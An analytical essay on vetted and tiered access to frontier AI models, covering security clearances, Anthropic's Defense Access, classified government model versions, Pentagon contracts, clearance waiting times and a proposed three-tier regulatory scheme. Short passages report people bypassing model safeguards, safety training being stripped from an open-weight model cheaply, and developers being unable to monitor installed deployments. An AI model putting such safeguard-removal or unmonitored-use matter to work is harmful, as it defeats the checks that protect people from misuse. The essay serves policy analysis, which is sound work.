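Someone with a security clearance can use an ordinary paid Claude account to summarize public reports about a hacking group or write scripts to sort her files. If she uploads a malware sample and the safeguards block her request, telling Claude about her clearance doesn't give her approved access. She also can't paste in a classified report, because the service isn't authorized to hold one.

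A person with a security clearance applies for Anthropic's Defense Access as an individual, using a passport and a description of their work. Anthropic's list of evidence does not include a clearance. A government red team must also apply and show that it has the skill and authority to run its tests. OpenAI has a separate application form for governments and does not name a clearance as grounds for approval.

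Anthropic approves her, and she can use Claude to take apart samples from her own research. She still can't use it for her job, because individual approval covers only her and Anthropic treats security work for a customer as external use. Her employer would have to join the programme and then get a second approval for the service it provides to the agency. If it wanted Red Team Access, it would also have to attest that it carries out background checks. Her clearance would presumably satisfy that condition but none of the others.

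On the agency's Top Secret network, she can use the installed model with classified samples if she has a need to know what they contain. Her Defense Access is irrelevant there because it belongs to an account on Anthropic's commercial service. The Pentagon had also ordered Anthropic's products off its systems. The installed version and its developer's agreement with the Pentagon determine whether the model helps her write a decoder for the malware.

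If she moves to another defence contract, her clearance should transfer quickly. The Performance Accountability Council reported that such transfers within the department took up to two days on average. The new programme must still decide which of its data she needs.

Her clearance can therefore get her into an environment that runs a more permissive model, but it does not reduce refusals by any model outside that environment. Anthropic's approval gives her no right to classified data.

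### Models on classified networks

At least some classified versions differ from the commercial ones. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* described models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence documents and important foreign languages. Anthropic limited them to people working in classified environments. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

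This change makes sense for the work. Documents marked Top Secret are routine on a Top Secret network, but an ordinary model may refuse to work with them because they look like leaks.

The Pentagon wanted to go further. According to Reuters, as relayed by CGTN (2026), it pressed OpenAI, Anthropic and others to offer their tools on classified networks without the standard restrictions they place on users. The companies responded differently:

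- OpenAI said it would not supply models with their "guardrails off". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company keeps full control of its safeguards, runs the models only in the cloud and has cleared staff involved.
- Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

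Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to stop the deal, wrote that Google could not veto how the government used its models. Turner called the contract's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Monitoring also varies by developer. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it cannot see how the Pentagon uses an installed copy of Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI says it can run and update its own classifiers on the classified service and check that users respect its limits. However, it said this while publicly defending its contract, and outsiders cannot inspect the system.

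Anthropic normally keeps verified commercial customers' data to look for misuse, but only the government and its contractors could monitor what cleared users did with Claude on a classified network.

It is harder to tell whether classified users get new models later. Anthropic's account in court implies some delay, since the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it. But Vincent reported that the Pentagon's Emil Michael said in September that users of the Maven intelligence platform had seen "newer versions" of ChatGPT, so classified systems do get updates. The official's complaint about working much faster with Claude at home than on government systems is poor evidence of a delay, because it concerned the unclassified GenAI.mil portal and was mainly about missing tools and connections rather than an old model.

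### Waiting times and mistaken refusals

In September 2026, ClearanceJobs reported average waiting times for contractors' employees:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

More than half of each wait comes after the investigators have finished. Hiring more investigators would therefore help less than one might expect.

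These figures are hard to compare with older ones because DCSA used to report times for the fastest 90% of cases and now reports the average for all cases. The Performance Accountability Council, which still uses the older method, gives 60 days for a Top Secret investigation, down from 157, and describes steady improvement. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. Excluding the slowest tenth of cases probably explains part of the difference between 60 and 97 days, but the council's figure also includes people who aren't contractors.

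Many people can start work before the process ends. DCSA can grant an interim Secret clearance after reviewing the questionnaire, fingerprints, proof of citizenship and any relevant local records. The council estimates that about 80% of workers across all types of government vetting do not have to wait for a final decision before starting work, but only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate.

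Continuous vetting can also cause delays. During one quarter of 2026, the number of unresolved alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000. Contractors complained that an open alert could stop an employee from joining a new project, with no deadline for resolving it. Appeals can take months more. Jones describes a software engineer who lost her case 266 days after receiving a statement of reasons, 43 of them during a government shutdown. Her case may not be typical.

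Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access looks very fast by comparison, but it is a target rather than a measured average, and Anthropic was already missing its target for Red Team Access. Anthropic also checks much less than a clearance investigation does. For example, it does not have to judge whether a foreign government could put pressure on the applicant through a relative.

Neither company's programme guide reports how many genuine applicants the company rejects or how many approved customers misuse their access, so outsiders cannot work out an error rate. Both companies warn that their safeguards may still block legitimate work after approval. OpenAI asks affected customers to send support staff the exact message and a short description of the task. That may help with the next request, but an analyst responding to an attack may not have time to wait for an answer.

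The government's record on mistakes is also incomplete. The void DCSA hearings show that a formal appeal can be unfair, but they also led a separate office to review each case, which does not happen for rejected applicants to a commercial programme.

### Leaks and substitutes

Verification only controls access to the abilities a developer holds back. Someone who can do enough harm with a generally available model does not need to steal a verified account. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model, with custom software built around it, to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Restricting the best models would not have prevented this.

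People can also get past a model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. A developer that hosts the model can at least respond, as Anthropic did with a new classifier.

The developer of an open-weight model has no such remedy. In one experiment, researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. An open-weight model as good at hacking as a restricted one would therefore make the restriction much less useful, even if the open model's developer had trained it to refuse.

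How long that takes is uncertain. In June, Anthropic forecast that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months, but its forecast covered closed models as well as open ones. That month, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that some open models were closing in on the best closed ones in cyber tests. Closed models still led in the most difficult reasoning about how to exploit flaws. Hurel was sceptical of the common claim that open models trail by a matter of months, but gave no estimate of her own.

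Restrictions can therefore at most delay a determined opponent, probably by months rather than years. For cyber defence, the value of that delay depends on how many flaws people fix before it ends. Restrictions are more useful against people who lack the skill to run an open model or build tools around it, and who would otherwise ask a chatbot.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

Hurel's main concern was that governments and companies increasingly treat access to AI as a national security matter, which lets a small group decide who gets it out of public view. She accepted that there were reasonable arguments for vetting users and releasing models in stages, but described three harms from the way this was being done.

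Each developer and government makes its own access rules. Some security researchers did not understand what kind of access a developer had given them or how far they could test a model. Independent evaluators had a similar problem, because an EU code asks developers to give them "appropriate access" without defining the term.

Exclusion mostly affects people outside the United States. The June directive showed that allied users could lose a model overnight. The policy was meant to keep powerful AI away from China, but it could win customers for Chinese developers. Hurel expected the risk of losing access to encourage countries to build their own models or adopt Chinese open ones, and noted that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

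Hurel used "capture" to mean that a government can shape what companies offer by negotiating with them one at a time. A company has little power to refuse, especially if early access to its models can also help it win contracts.

The Pentagon's agreements fit this last argument well. In February, OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer. Two months later, Google reportedly accepted weaker ones. With a common standard, Google could have pointed to a minimum that all its rivals also had to meet. But the standard would have protected the companies only if the department accepted it, and the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over two restrictions.

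Supporters of graded release have a good answer to part of the critique. If developers abolished their tiers, they would probably block the riskiest requests for all customers rather than give everyone the full model, and a hospital's security team would lose the help it now gets with malware. Tiers also let a developer start with a few users and expand access as its safeguards improve. Waiting for an international standard could leave defenders without useful tools for years.

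Hurel anticipated the objection about delay. She proposed that developers and governments first agree on basic disclosure, a shared vocabulary and published criteria for trusted users, and leave formal standards until later. Tiered access could continue in the meantime.

Anthropic's October rules partly met Hurel's demand for published criteria, at least for the company's own customers. They did less about recourse, and the US government still helps decide who gets Specialized Access. The government's own framework for covered models remained secret. Hurel's argument therefore applies more strongly to the government's part in tiering than to a company that publishes its rules and lets individuals apply.

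### A proposal for three public tiers

In autumn 2026, Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation, a US organization, proposed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that public bodies, rather than developers, should set the tiers. They separate the decision about how capable an AI system may become from the decision about who may use a system below that limit.

| | Tier 1: Learning | Tier 2: Exploration | Tier 3: Full-scale frontier AI |
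|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Teaching people about AI | Research and development | The most capable and consequential work |
| Who gets access | Anyone, even anonymously | Users who register or prove their identity as capability rises | Vetted organizations with an approved purpose |
| Are the weights public? | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Records of use | None needed | Kept for identified users | Full logs |

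A system gets a score from 1 to 3 on each of four scales: capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). Its tier *T* is the highest of the four scores:

*T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>}

Suppose a coding agent scores 2 for capability, but its owner lets it work for hours and change live systems without asking. Under the proposal, this much autonomy pushes a system towards Tier 3, and an autonomy score of 3 puts the whole system there, however modest the underlying model. The rule stops developers from offsetting a dangerous feature with a reassuring one, but it could also put many everyday coding tools out of individuals' reach.

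A second formula sets how widely people may use the system. *X* is the breadth of access, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone:

*X* ≤ *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*)

The limit *B* must not rise as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and must not fall as *S* increases. The second condition suits demonstrated safety, since better evidence should allow wider access. But *S* also includes the declared use, and a riskier use is supposed to move a system into a stricter tier. A single number cannot easily represent both, so a regulator would have to separate them before applying the formula.

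The proposal also sets an upper limit on capability, *C*<sub>max</sub>, above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any conditions. It takes this limit from a separate report on what the foundation calls the SAFE AI Operating Point and gives no figure for it. The report's five dimensions are capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics, which are hard to combine into one number. Without a figure or a test, a developer cannot know whether its next model would exceed the limit.

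It is also unclear how the tiers would apply to products like Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. If regulators rated the model without its safeguards, both products would probably fall into Tier 3, and the public would lose access to Fable. If they rated it with the safeguards, Fable might qualify for a lower tier, but regulators would have to check how easily people could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic currently gives the public most of the model's abilities and blocks the rest, which MAIAM does not clearly allow.

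In MAIAM, Toh and Jain consider having developers or regulators decide each system's tier, but recommend an independent body that would certify it from published tests and the developer's declarations. National AI safety institutes would certify systems domestically, and an international standards body would publish common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) does for internet protocols. The comparison is limited because IETF standards are voluntary, while Tier 3 would work only if someone could enforce it. Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights leak and that some developers will publish theirs anyway.

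They cover individual users in much less detail. Their scales classify AI systems, and they include no criteria comparable to the 13 guidelines for deciding which organizations deserve Tier 3 access. They also provide no appeal for a developer that disputes its tier or a researcher whose application fails. If the same institute assigned the tiers, ran access and heard complaints, it would be reviewing its own decisions. The Pentagon had to stop DCSA's hearings for that reason.
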